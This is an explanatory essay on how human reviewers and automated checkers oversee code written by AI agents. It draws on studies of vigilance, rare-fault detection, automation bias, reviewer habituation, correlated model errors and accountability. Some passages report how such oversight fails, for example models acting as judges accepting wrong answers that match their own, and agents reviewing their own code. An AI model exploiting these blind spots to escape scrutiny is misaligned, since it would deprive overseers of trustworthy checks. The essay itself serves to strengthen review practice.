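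*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a research review written with tank crews in mind, reports that detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and then more slowly. In later experiments, at least half of the total loss came within 15 minutes. A half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone message urging people to try harder also improved it sharply, but warning them to expect more signals at a certain time made no difference.

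Code reviewers have some advantages over Mackworth's participants. A fault in code stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, whereas a skipped step was over in a second. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance tests and reading medical scans. Reviewers can also stop when they like. In some experiments where people monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once, their detection rate hardly declined over several hours, though they missed signals throughout.

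Other features of code review make it harder to stay attentive. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people lose the ability to tell signals from background mainly in very demanding tasks, such as ones that require them to hold a lot in memory or that present events quickly. A reviewer who traces a refund through six files has to remember what the first five did, and when agents are writing the code, another change is always waiting for review.

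The closest test with code is *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), in which 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a change of five short files. The first and last files each contained one fault, and some participants saw those two files in the opposite order. One fault denied a discount to customers who should have received it. When its file came first, 34 of 56 people found it, but when it came last, only 18 of 50 did. The other fault charged the wrong shipping rate. When its file came first, 26 of 50 people found it, compared with 24 of 56 when it came last, a difference that could be due to chance.

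The first file was on participants' screens for 8.6 minutes on average, and the last for 6.1. Yet nearly three-quarters of the participants thought a fault's position made no difference to whether they found it. The whole change was at most 315 lines long, within the 400-line limit the industry case study recommends. Attention can apparently decline within a single change of acceptable size, although the participants may instead have had too many details to remember by the end.

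### Faults that hardly ever appear

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search simulated X-ray images of bags for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in 100 did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites this increase. The images stayed in view until the volunteers answered, so the increase can't be due to the tools disappearing too soon.

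Experts have the same difficulty. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 scans in a session where half showed cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% missed in the clinic.

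People also seem to adjust to how often each kind of target appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer at the online shop who corrects an unclear variable name every day will stay good at that, but may never have seen two simultaneous refunds add up to more than the payment, a far more expensive fault to miss.

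The exact percentages don't carry over to code. Someone searching a bag can recognize a hammer by sight, but a reviewer has to work out what happens when two requests arrive together to find the refund fault. That probably makes a rare fault in code harder to find than a rare object in a picture, but nobody has measured the effect of rarity on code reviewers.

When targets are rare, people seem to demand more evidence before they report one, and to give up sooner when they haven't found one (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*). In code review, the first effect would mean that reviewers approve more, and the second that they inspect less.

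### An assistant that is usually right

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how people check automation that works well most of the time. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulator. In the first, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people the system's reliability stayed the same, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. People with the constant system caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the changing system caught about four-fifths.

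When people in the second experiment had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the failures with either system. So when they had other tasks and missed failures, the cause was both the extra work and their trust in the automation. The lead usually has other tasks too, with several agents running and decisions waiting. If an agent behaves the same way every day, the lead has little reason to interrupt that work to check it.

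Automation bias can affect people who do look, unlike complacency, which means not looking. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested 29 professional developers who reviewed programs with or without an AI-written review to start from. Those who started from the AI's review tended to concentrate on the places it had flagged. They reported more low-severity problems than the others but no more high-severity ones, and saved no time. If the shop's automated reviewer comments on three lines of the refund code, a human reviewer may check those lines carefully and never look at the line that resends requests to the bank.

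Lisanne Bainbridge foresaw much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which usually includes monitoring the automation. A company installs the system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. The operator also has to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation, but by then has gone months without practice.

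A lead who only approves an agent's changes is in much the same position. The lead does have more time, since a pull request, unlike a failing boiler, can usually wait until tomorrow. But better automation also makes serious faults rarer among the changes that people read. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes have a serious defect, and an automated reviewer catches 30 and gets them fixed before a person sees them. The share of changes with a serious defect falls from 5% to 2%. The team is better off, but the remaining 20 defects are now harder for a person to notice.

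### When approving more is reasonable

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the effects of rare faults on a reviewer's sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell a faulty change from a sound one, and the criterion is how strong the evidence has to be before the reviewer objects. A reviewer who approves more changes may have lost sensitivity, raised the criterion, or both.

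The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more common it is in faulty changes than in sound ones. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, the reviewer should object when that number is greater than

(1 − p)/p × (cost of a needless objection)/(cost of a missed defect)

where p is the share of changes with a serious defect. If the two costs are equal, the criterion is 4 when p is 20%, and 49 when p is 2%.

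Suppose a reviewer sees that a change resends requests to the bank without checking whether the first one went through. Say 60% of seriously faulty changes contain a sign this worrying, and 6% of sound ones do, so the strength of the evidence is 10 (60% divided by 6%). If 20% of changes are seriously faulty (p = 20%), 1,000 changes include 120 faulty ones and 48 sound ones with such a sign, so 71% of objections would be right. If p is 2%, the numbers are 12 and 59, and only 17% would be right. If a wrong objection and a wrong approval are equally bad, the reviewer should object in the first case and approve in the second, despite reading with the same care in both.

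For a payment service, missing a serious defect does more harm than a needless objection. If it does ten times as much, the criterion at 2% falls from 49 to 4.9, and the reviewer should object after all. A team can correct a criterion that has drifted too high by reminding reviewers how much harm a missed defect would do. The phone call in Mackworth's experiment may have worked in a similar way.

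That wouldn't be enough for a reviewer who skims the change and never sees the resent requests. Skimming can also be a sensible use of time when serious defects are rare. A reviewer who catches half of them finds ten in 100 changes if 20% of the changes have one, but only one if 2% do. If reviewers are skimming, the team should know it and not count their approvals as checks.

Many vigilance experiments have found that the criterion for reporting a signal rises during a watch while sensitivity stays about the same. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that participants may simply be learning how rare the signals are. This is harder for code reviewers to learn, because they usually know only about the faults that they or their colleagues find. If 10% of changes have a serious defect and a reviewer catches half of them, the reviewer sees a defect in 5% of changes. If the reviewer starts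 to skim and catches only a fifth, that figure drops to 2%. The reviewer could easily conclude that the agent has improved, and read even less.

### What 400 reviewers did over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether this happens with AI-written code. Yu, Jia and colleagues followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in open-source projects on GitHub, 11,429 reviews in all. They divided each person's reviews chronologically into tenths, so the first tenth contained everyone's earliest reviews and the last tenth their most recent.

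| Measure | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Comments fell by 22%. The rise in approvals is smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%, when Yu and colleagues compare the first half of each person's reviews with the second half. The approval rate rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28%, and didn't change for 20%. Even in the last tenth, fewer than half of the reviews were approvals, and most of the rest were comments that neither approved nor formally requested changes.

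The median time between opening a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half to 13.5 hours in the second. Yu and colleagues think the requests were waiting longer in a queue, which seems more likely than reviewers spending longer reading them.

The researchers conclude that the results best fit habituation under a growing workload, in which people inspect less after a series of good experiences. The main rival explanation is that the agents got better. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and if their code had fewer faults, reviewers would have been right to approve more of it.

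Yu and colleagues looked for ways to tell the two explanations apart. Pull requests didn't get smaller, so the later ones weren't obviously easier. A reviewer's experience predicted approval, and the calendar date added almost nothing to the prediction. If better agents were the whole explanation, the date should have mattered more. But this is a weak test, because many people in the study had fewer than 20 reviews, and experience and date rise together. People may also have learned to give the agents better instructions, which would improve the code as a project gained experience.

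In the same projects, approvals of people's pull requests fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' pull requests rose. This rules out a general drop in standards, but it is equally consistent with agents improving and with reviewers getting used to them. People who had reviewed more than one agent became more approving of Codex, Copilot and Devin by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points. This seems to count slightly against improvement, because the three agents would have had to improve at about the same rate. However, those figures rest on a few dozen cases, and approvals of Cursor, a fourth agent, fell.

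The main evidence from Yu and colleagues is that the more a reviewer's approval rate rose, the more their comments fell. Reviewers whose rate rose by more than 10 points wrote about half a comment less per review. The researchers argue that reviewers who had merely gained justified trust would still have inspected the code as thoroughly. But a comment usually records a problem, so a reviewer who reads every line of a better change will also approve it more often and comment less.

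The data therefore can't rule out that reviewers responded correctly to better code, as the researchers acknowledge. Habituation is still plausible, given what happens to radiologists and pilots, and both may have happened at once. To separate the two, a study would have to hold code quality constant, for example by giving experienced reviewers some pull requests from the first months again, mixed in with new ones.

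### Whether an AI label restores attention

Labelling AI-written code is an easy way to remind people to read it carefully, and reviewers say they do. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they need more evidence before approving a pull request written by AI. If they were still unsure, 44% would block approval of an AI-written change, and 19% would block one written by a person. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers rated how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a revision that had passed its automated tests. For changes that reorganize code without altering what it does, 146 were less willing to accept a revision from AI than from a person, and 21 were more willing.

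These are statements of intention, and they don't fit easily with the silent approvals at the company that He and colleagues studied, or with the rising approvals in the GitHub data. Experiments that varied only the label give a better idea of its effect.

In the most encouraging study, a 2024 laboratory experiment by Tang and colleagues, 28 participants had to check and repair code written by a language model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that people could not reliably recognize machine-generated code by themselves. Telling them where the code came from increased some kinds of checking and improved their performance, according to Rahman and colleagues. But the participants worked on short pieces of code that they had to fix, which takes closer attention than deciding whether to approve somebody else's change.

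*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used an eye tracker to study how 32 practitioners reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but some sections were labelled as the work of an AI tool. Participants looked at the labelled sections for longer, spending an extra 15 seconds, or 60%, on one section of 25 lines. But the distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used to measure how thoroughly they read, didn't change. This measure is imperfect, because someone can also be more thorough by reading the same lines twice. The study didn't count the faults people found, so it doesn't show whether the extra time was useful.

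Two larger experiments found no effect of labels on people's judgments. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed code revision. Whether the label attributed the revision to a person or to AI made no clear difference, but people accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complicated. Simpler code might therefore help reviewers catch mistakes more than a label would.

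In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code. The description of each piece indicated whether its author had used AI and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer. Disclosing the use of AI had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they left. Some may not have noticed the disclosure, and nobody asked them afterwards whether they had. They were also used to AI, with 98% using it to write code themselves, and the disclosure named a human author who had used it as a tool.

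Participants did rate identical code as better, more readable and more secure when it seemed to come from a senior engineer. Reviewers at the shop might therefore think better of agent-written code submitted by the lead than of the same code from a new employee. Three of the four pieces of code in the study contained planted faults, yet some participants left no comments on them, and partway through the study the researchers began to require at least one.

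So a label may add some seconds to reading time, but none of these experiments shows that it helps reviewers find more faults before a merge. Any effect would probably also wear off. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that people may stop noticing a label that appears on nearly every change, and at the company in He and colleagues' study about 90% of pull requests had one.

The request shown with the label may be more useful than the label itself. In the eye-tracking study, the label included the request that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used it in their review. Some compared the code with the request line by line, and others read it as an explanation. A reviewer who can see that someone asked for "refunds up to the amount paid" has a specific requirement to check the code against. In the material collected by Agarwal and colleagues, practitioners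 complained that reconstructing the purpose of AI-written code is slow and draining, so including the request might also make reviewers more willing to keep reading.

### Shorter sessions and smaller changes

Breaks have the longest track record of any remedy. A lead with eight hours of review a week can split it into half-hour sessions with other work in between, which takes almost no extra effort. That should help with tiredness, but it can't do much about the expectation, built up over months of good changes, that the next one will be good too.

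The evidence for smaller changes is mixed. *The effects of change-decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) compared reviews of changes that combined several purposes with reviews of the same work split up by purpose. Reviewers of the split changes reported fewer problems that weren't real, but they didn't find more defects. Splitting therefore seems to save time on false alarms, but the evidence that it helps reviewers catch faults is indirect, such as the results on reading speed and on the last file in a change.

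Fregnan and colleagues suggest that review tools could show the most problematic files first, or that authors could tell reviewers where to begin. Most tools sort files by name, so the riskiest file may well come last. The shop could instruct its agents to list the files that move money at the top of every pull request. Reviewers would have no more attention to give, but they would spend their first ten minutes on the refund code and leave the button until last.

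Some obvious ways to make people search more thoroughly have failed in the laboratory. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several earlier attempts. Showing people which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at made no difference, and neither did making them wait before they could answer. Recording them on video improved detection overall, but they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Keeping the approve button inactive for five minutes would probably not make reviewers look more closely.

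### Planted defects

Airports use a more promising method. They sometimes add an image of a gun or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag, then tell the screener it was a test. Becker and colleagues studied whether planted targets like these help people find the real ones. In their third experiment, 32 students searched for two rare letters among similar shapes. Adding displays that were certain to contain one of the letters raised detection in the ordinary displays from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no clear increase in false alarms.

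The gain was specific to what the researchers planted. In the second experiment, when they planted only one of the two letters, people got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in the third experiment showed that the students didn't examine more of each display but looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often, which suggests why the gain was so specific. If the shop planted only race conditions, its reviewers might get better at finding them and still overlook a second function that calculates the same balance.

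Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve searches for rare targets, and only brief periods of common targets with feedback worked. These periods also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases didn't improve detection over having two people read each scan.

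No experiment has tested planted defects as a way to keep code reviewers alert. They would also take a lot of reviewers' time at the rate Becker and colleagues used in the laboratory, which was one planted target for every three ordinary displays. A lead who reads sixteen changes a week would have to read about five more. At half an hour each, those would take two and a half of the eight hours.

Planting faults at a lower rate could still show how well people are reviewing. Suppose an agent prepares two faulty changes a week, based on faults the shop has had before. The shop would need to block these changes from merging, whatever the reviewer decides, and tell the reviewer about the fault straight afterwards. After ten weeks, a reviewer who had found 12 of the 20 faults would probably have a true detection rate between 36% and 81%. That range is wide, but an approval rate doesn't measure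 missed faults at all. If the planted faults stay equally difficult, a fall in detection over time would also be evidence that attention is fading, because improvements in the agent couldn't explain the fall.

### Rotation and audits of approval streaks

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of the agents' pull requests, and having a second person check long runs of approvals. They also suggest showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed, alongside data on later defects. The study didn't test any of these proposals.

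Rotating reviewers has a clear drawback. At Microsoft, reviewers who knew the files usually gave deeper feedback, so a fresh reviewer may pay more attention but understand less. If two people at the shop know the payment service, they could take alternate weeks. If only one does, bringing in someone from another team for variety would probably make the reviews worse, at least until that person had learned the service.

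An audit that looks for long streaks of approvals relies on poor evidence of carelessness, because a reviewer who rightly approves 95% of changes has a 36% chance of approving the next 20 in a row. Someone who skims can also avoid a streak by objecting to a variable name now and then. An audit becomes useful when a second person rereads some of the approved changes without knowing what the first reviewer thought. The lead's weekly sample could include a few changes that reviewers approved without comment, as well as those nobody reviewed.

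If people reviewed only code that moves money or shapes the design, they would spend less time reading, and a larger share of the changes they read would have serious defects. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes have a serious defect, and 15 of those are among the 100 changes that affect payments or the design. Reviewers who read only those 100 would see a serious defect in 15% of changes instead of 2%. No experiment has tested this with code, but the radiologists missed far fewer cancers when cancers were common. The other 900 changes would still contain five serious defects, and only an automated reviewer would have a chance of finding them before the merge.

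## When a second checker helps and when it repeats the first one's mistakes

The online shop would have both a person and an automated reviewer check any change that moves money or shapes the design. If each misses 30% of serious faults, the share that gets past both is 9% (30% × 30%) only when their errors are independent, meaning that the faults the first checker misses are no harder than any others for the second to catch.

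### Why two checks don't simply multiply

The chance that both checkers miss a fault is

m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1 − m1)·m2(1 − m2))

m1 and m2 are the shares of faults that each checker misses, and r is the correlation between their misses. r is 0 if the checkers err independently and 1 if they always miss the same faults. If each checker misses 30% of faults, the share that both miss is 9% plus r times 21%.

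| Correlation (r) | Faults that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 13.2% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 25.8% | 14% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

At r = 0.5, the second checker removes only half as many faults as multiplying the miss rates would suggest. A much weaker but independent checker that missed 65% of faults would also leave 19.5%. A team choosing a second reviewer therefore shouldn't automatically pick the one with the best score.

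Misses can be correlated even if the checkers never see each other's work. Suppose half of all faults are easy and half are hard, and each checker misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, or 30% overall. Working separately, they would both miss 1% of the easy faults and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% of all faults, which makes the correlation (r) about 0.2. Some correlation is therefore normal, and automated reviews like those that replaced human ones at the company He and colleagues studied may add less protection than their number suggests.

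### Separately written programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system takes the majority's answer. Engineers once hoped this would make software very reliable, because the chance of several versions failing together would be the product of their small individual chances. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of an extra, thoroughly tested version.

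Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and the two that Knight and Leveson describe came from gaps in knowledge. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Others knew that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero, but forgot that this is also true at 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which they had rewritten after problems in an earlier experiment. Students at both universities made the same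 mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with agents. They combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. On the next million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. They also paired programs from different tools that had each failed at least once, and in 87 of the 158 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller one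 can sometimes contain them.

Voting still reduced failures, from 387 inputs for the average program to 131 for the average group of three. More than half of all the individual failures came from one bad program, which two correct programs can outvote. But if two of the three make the same mistake, it wins the vote, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. A second checker therefore protects well against one program's mistake, but much less against a misunderstanding that seems reasonable to everyone.

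These experiments compared authors, and reviewing may be easier than writing. A reviewer can sometimes recognize a mistake they would have made. But a reviewer who also believes the circle has to pass through all three points has no reason to object to the code.

### Models that give the same wrong answer

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a team gains by using different models. Twelve models solved 224 programming problems. A simulated vote among five of their solutions raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement expected if failures were independent, and the figure dropped to 24% when all five solutions came from the same model. Changing the instructions, even to ask for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference.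 Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest input a program has to accept, where a team most wants a second check.

Many teams get a second check by opening a new session with the same model and telling it to be a strict reviewer. Nogueira and colleagues varied the instructions for writing code, so their result is only indirect evidence about this practice, but it suggests that changing the model would help more than changing the instructions.

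Even when the checker is a different model, its errors are far from independent of the first model's. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Better models may therefore not be more independent checkers.

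Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, with each judge's own answers as the key for marking other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted a wrong answer whenever they had made the same mistake. A model can therefore favour work like its own without knowing who wrote it. Epoch AI's staff saw models prefer their own output to better work by people, which may be a different effect. Hiding the author's name might reduce a preference for familiar work, but it can't help a reviewer catch a mistake it shares with the author. Neither study tested code review.

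A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In the legal knowledge test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

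Code review doesn't have to work by majority, though. If one of 15 reviewers reports the double refund and proves it with a failing test, it doesn't matter that the other 14 approved. The shop should ask its reviewers for objections with evidence instead of counting their verdicts. It would get more false alarms, but running a test is a quick way to dismiss one.

### Two people watching one automated monitor

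People can share blind spots too, particularly when they rely on the same machine. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared 48 two-person student crews with 48 students working alone on a simulated flight. Skitka's *Automation*, a longer report for NASA, describes the experiment. An automated monitor prompted the students to respond to gauges and map positions, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the monitor could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

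Across both groups, they missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%, and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crews did no better than individuals on either measure. If two people had each missed 31% of the events independently and either could have reported an event, a crew would have missed about 10%.

The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so they may have been too busy to help much. They may also have made less effort because they shared the task, which is called social loafing. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting flashes on a screen as people working alone.

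Telling students that they must verify the monitor's instructions didn't clearly help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each one. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, from 3.84 with ordinary training to 2.59, but had no effect on missed events. A warning can make someone check a machine's instructions, but it is harder to notice when the machine fails to report something.

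A reviewer may likewise read a change less closely when an automated review has found nothing. Having a human reviewer next doesn't make the tool itself less thorough, but the people who set it up may rely on that reviewer and, for example, limit the tool to a few comments per change. The change's author may also submit rougher work, expecting the two reviews to catch any problems.

This kind of reliance can cancel most of the benefit. Suppose a person who would miss 30% of faults alone misses 50% when an automated reviewer has gone first. If the automated reviewer misses 30% and r is 0.5, both miss about 26%. Adding the second checker would reduce the share of missed faults by only about four percentage points, from 30%.

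For its most important changes, the shop could have the human reviewer read the code and write down any concerns before opening the automated review. In the experiment with 29 developers, those who started from an AI-written review concentrated on the places it had flagged, and reading the code first should avoid that. However, the reviewer would spend some time on small faults the tool would have found anyway.

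### How AI review works in practice

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of AI review so far, covers 1.02 million pull requests in 207 open-source projects. It compares the period before AI reviewers with two later ones, the first when language models commented on changes and the second when agents could also look through the project and run tools. The time to a decision fell from 8.5 to 6 days per thousand changed lines in projects that adopted AI review gradually, and from 10.4 to 5.9 in those that took up agents quickly. Projects that had already used the earlier AI reviewers on most changes saw no clear improvement.

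Reviews involving AI weren't consistently better. The researchers counted "review smells", which are warning signs such as a very large change or a missing description. Between 69% and 76% of pull requests reviewed only by people had at least one, compared with 78% to 94% of those with AI involved in the review. Most of the difference comes from one smell, which is counted when a single reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. A project that runs the same AI tool on everything triggers it almost automatically, so the higher rate isn't evidence that the code got worse, and the researchers didn't count defects. But in such a project, the same checker, with the same blind spots, reviews nearly every change.

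Some of the time savings in the study may come from brief human reviews. In most reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents, an agent summarized the change and a person replied with one short comment. In one case the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the fix. The fix may well have been right, but this reviewer added little to the agent's work.

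*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, compares people's and agents' comments in 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code. More than 95% of agents' comments suggested an improvement or reported a defect. People did this too, but 31% of their comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. A reviewer who asks that may discover that the code does what its author intended, but that the intention was wrong.

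Projects adopted 56.5% of the ready-made code changes that people suggested and only 16.6% of those from agents. But agents made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, so each group had about 14,500 adopted. For defects alone, agents had roughly 5,500 adopted and people about 330, partly because people less often supply the corrected code. The agents clearly found useful things, but developers had to sort through about 73,000 unused suggestions from them, compared with 11,000 from people.

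Not all of those unused suggestions were mistakes. Of the 383 that the researchers examined, all of which had received a reply, 29% were incorrect and 16% were unnecessary. In another 24%, the developer fixed the problem differently, so the agent had probably found a real problem. The adoption rate therefore understates how often agents are right about a fault. It also doesn't measure how many faults they miss, which the formula depends on.

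An agent often reviews its own work. In the same data, only 928 conversations had an agent reviewing agent-written code, and in 94% of them the same agent wrote and reviewed the code. The practice seems common in companies too. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. In the survey, 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so has an interest in making self-review look like a problem.

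Most of these organizations don't seem to rely on agents alone. In the same survey, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. Verifying flags protects the team from false alarms, but it doesn't catch a mistake that the agent made while writing the code and missed again while reviewing it.

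### Which differences between checkers matter

The shop issued double refunds because the agent assumed that a refund hadn't gone through if the bank didn't answer. A new session of the same model, reading the same request and code, would probably find that assumption reasonable and miss the mistake.

A different model might catch mistakes the first one missed. Using one is cheap and worth doing, but the evidence suggests that it provides less than half the benefit of an independent checker. Some pairs of models in Nogueira and colleagues' study overlapped much less than others, so a team should try several combinations before choosing.

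Giving the reviewer other information can help even if it is the same model as the author. For example, the bank's documentation might state that a refund can succeed even when the reply arrives late. A reviewer that has read this can see what is wrong with sending the request again. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, İçöz and colleagues, 2025) tested how well two models could judge whether 492 short pieces of code were correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 64% of the time with a description of what the code should do and 56% without one. GPT-4o also did better with the description. Both models are now old, but a better model still can't check code against an unwritten requirement. The reviewer should get the original request and the bank's documents before it sees the author's summary, which may repeat the mistaken assumption.

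A test derived from the requirement is a different kind of check, because it runs the code and doesn't depend on anyone noticing a suspicious line. The requirement here is that no customer ever gets back more than they paid. The test could simulate a bank that makes the refund but takes a minute to reply, and count how much money leaves the account. Whoever writes the test should work from the requirement before looking at the code, or they may leave out the same case the code's author forgot. A fault in the requirement can still carry over into the test. Ron and colleagues traced some of the agents' failures to ambiguous wording in the specification, which a test writer could also misread.

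A person who knows payments might ask about the slow bank unprompted, because they have seen it happen before. The important difference is that person's knowledge, which being human or senior doesn't guarantee. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, long experience didn't keep one programmer from sharing faults with others, but a specialist in numerical analysis would probably have caught the mistake with cosines. In the comparison of human and AI comments, projects adopted 76% of people's suggestions that shared knowledge of the project, such as its conventions or recently renamed parts. That was the highest rate for any kind of suggestion, and agents rarely made that kind. At the shop, an accountant who can't read code could find a refund that appears twice in a sample month of accounts.

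The shop can check how much its reviewers' mistakes overlap by giving both the same planted faults and hiding each one's comments from the other. Suppose the person misses eight of 20 and the automated reviewer misses six. If they erred independently, they would both miss the same two or three. If they both miss the same five, r is about 0.6. Twenty faults are too few for a reliable estimate, but the lead can look at what those five have in common and choose the next checker to catch faults like them. If all five involve the bank's behaviour, for example, a test with a simulated bank would probably help more than a third reviewer.

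## Who answers for a change the assistant made

Some faults will reach customers however the online shop combines its checkers. After forty people get their refunds twice, the finance director asks who is responsible. The engineer whose name is on the pull request can truthfully say that one agent wrote the code, another reviewed it, and all the tests passed, but that probably won't satisfy the director. Whether the engineer deserves the blame depends on what they could have done about the fault before the merge.

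### Doing, approving, explaining and bearing the consequences

A programmer who writes the refund code by hand can explain it and suffers at least some of the consequences if it fails. A colleague approves it. When an agent writes the code, explaining it, approving it, and suffering the consequences can each fall to a different party.

The assistant makes the change and can also approve it if the team gives it permission. It can often explain how the code behaves, such as what happens when a bank is slow to reply, more clearly than a tired engineer can, but it can't explain a reason that nobody recorded. A person won't necessarily do better, since some engineers already submit changes they can't explain to reviewers.

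An agent can't bear the consequences, since it has nothing to lose. The company that sells it could, but its contracts usually rule that out. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) reports that Christoph Treude read the terms of nine AI coding tools and found that providers gave users rights to the output and made them responsible for its correctness. Those terms apply only between the provider and its customer. They don't determine what the shop owes its own customers or which of its employees should answer for the mistake.

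The shop and the people who work there bear the consequences of a change, even if agents do everything else. The shop can put an engineer's name on the change, but that doesn't help the engineer understand it.

### Whether accountability makes people check more carefully

Naming an engineer to answer for a change would be more useful if it made them read the change more closely. Much of the evidence comes from flight simulations. In one that Skitka describes, half of 80 students had an automated monitor like the one in the crew experiment. Those students missed 41% of the six events that the monitor failed to report, while students without it missed 3%. The monitor still raised the average score across all 100 events from about 84 to 89, so removing it would have been a poor solution.

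In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested another solution by making some students accountable for their performance on a similar task. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions from the monitor. Accountability for other parts of the task didn't have the same benefit.

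The company that He and colleagues studied set a target for merged pull requests. An engineer held strictly accountable for such a target can have a strong incentive to approve the refund code without reading it. To get the benefit that Skitka and colleagues found, the shop would have to ask its reviewers to account for the faults they let through.

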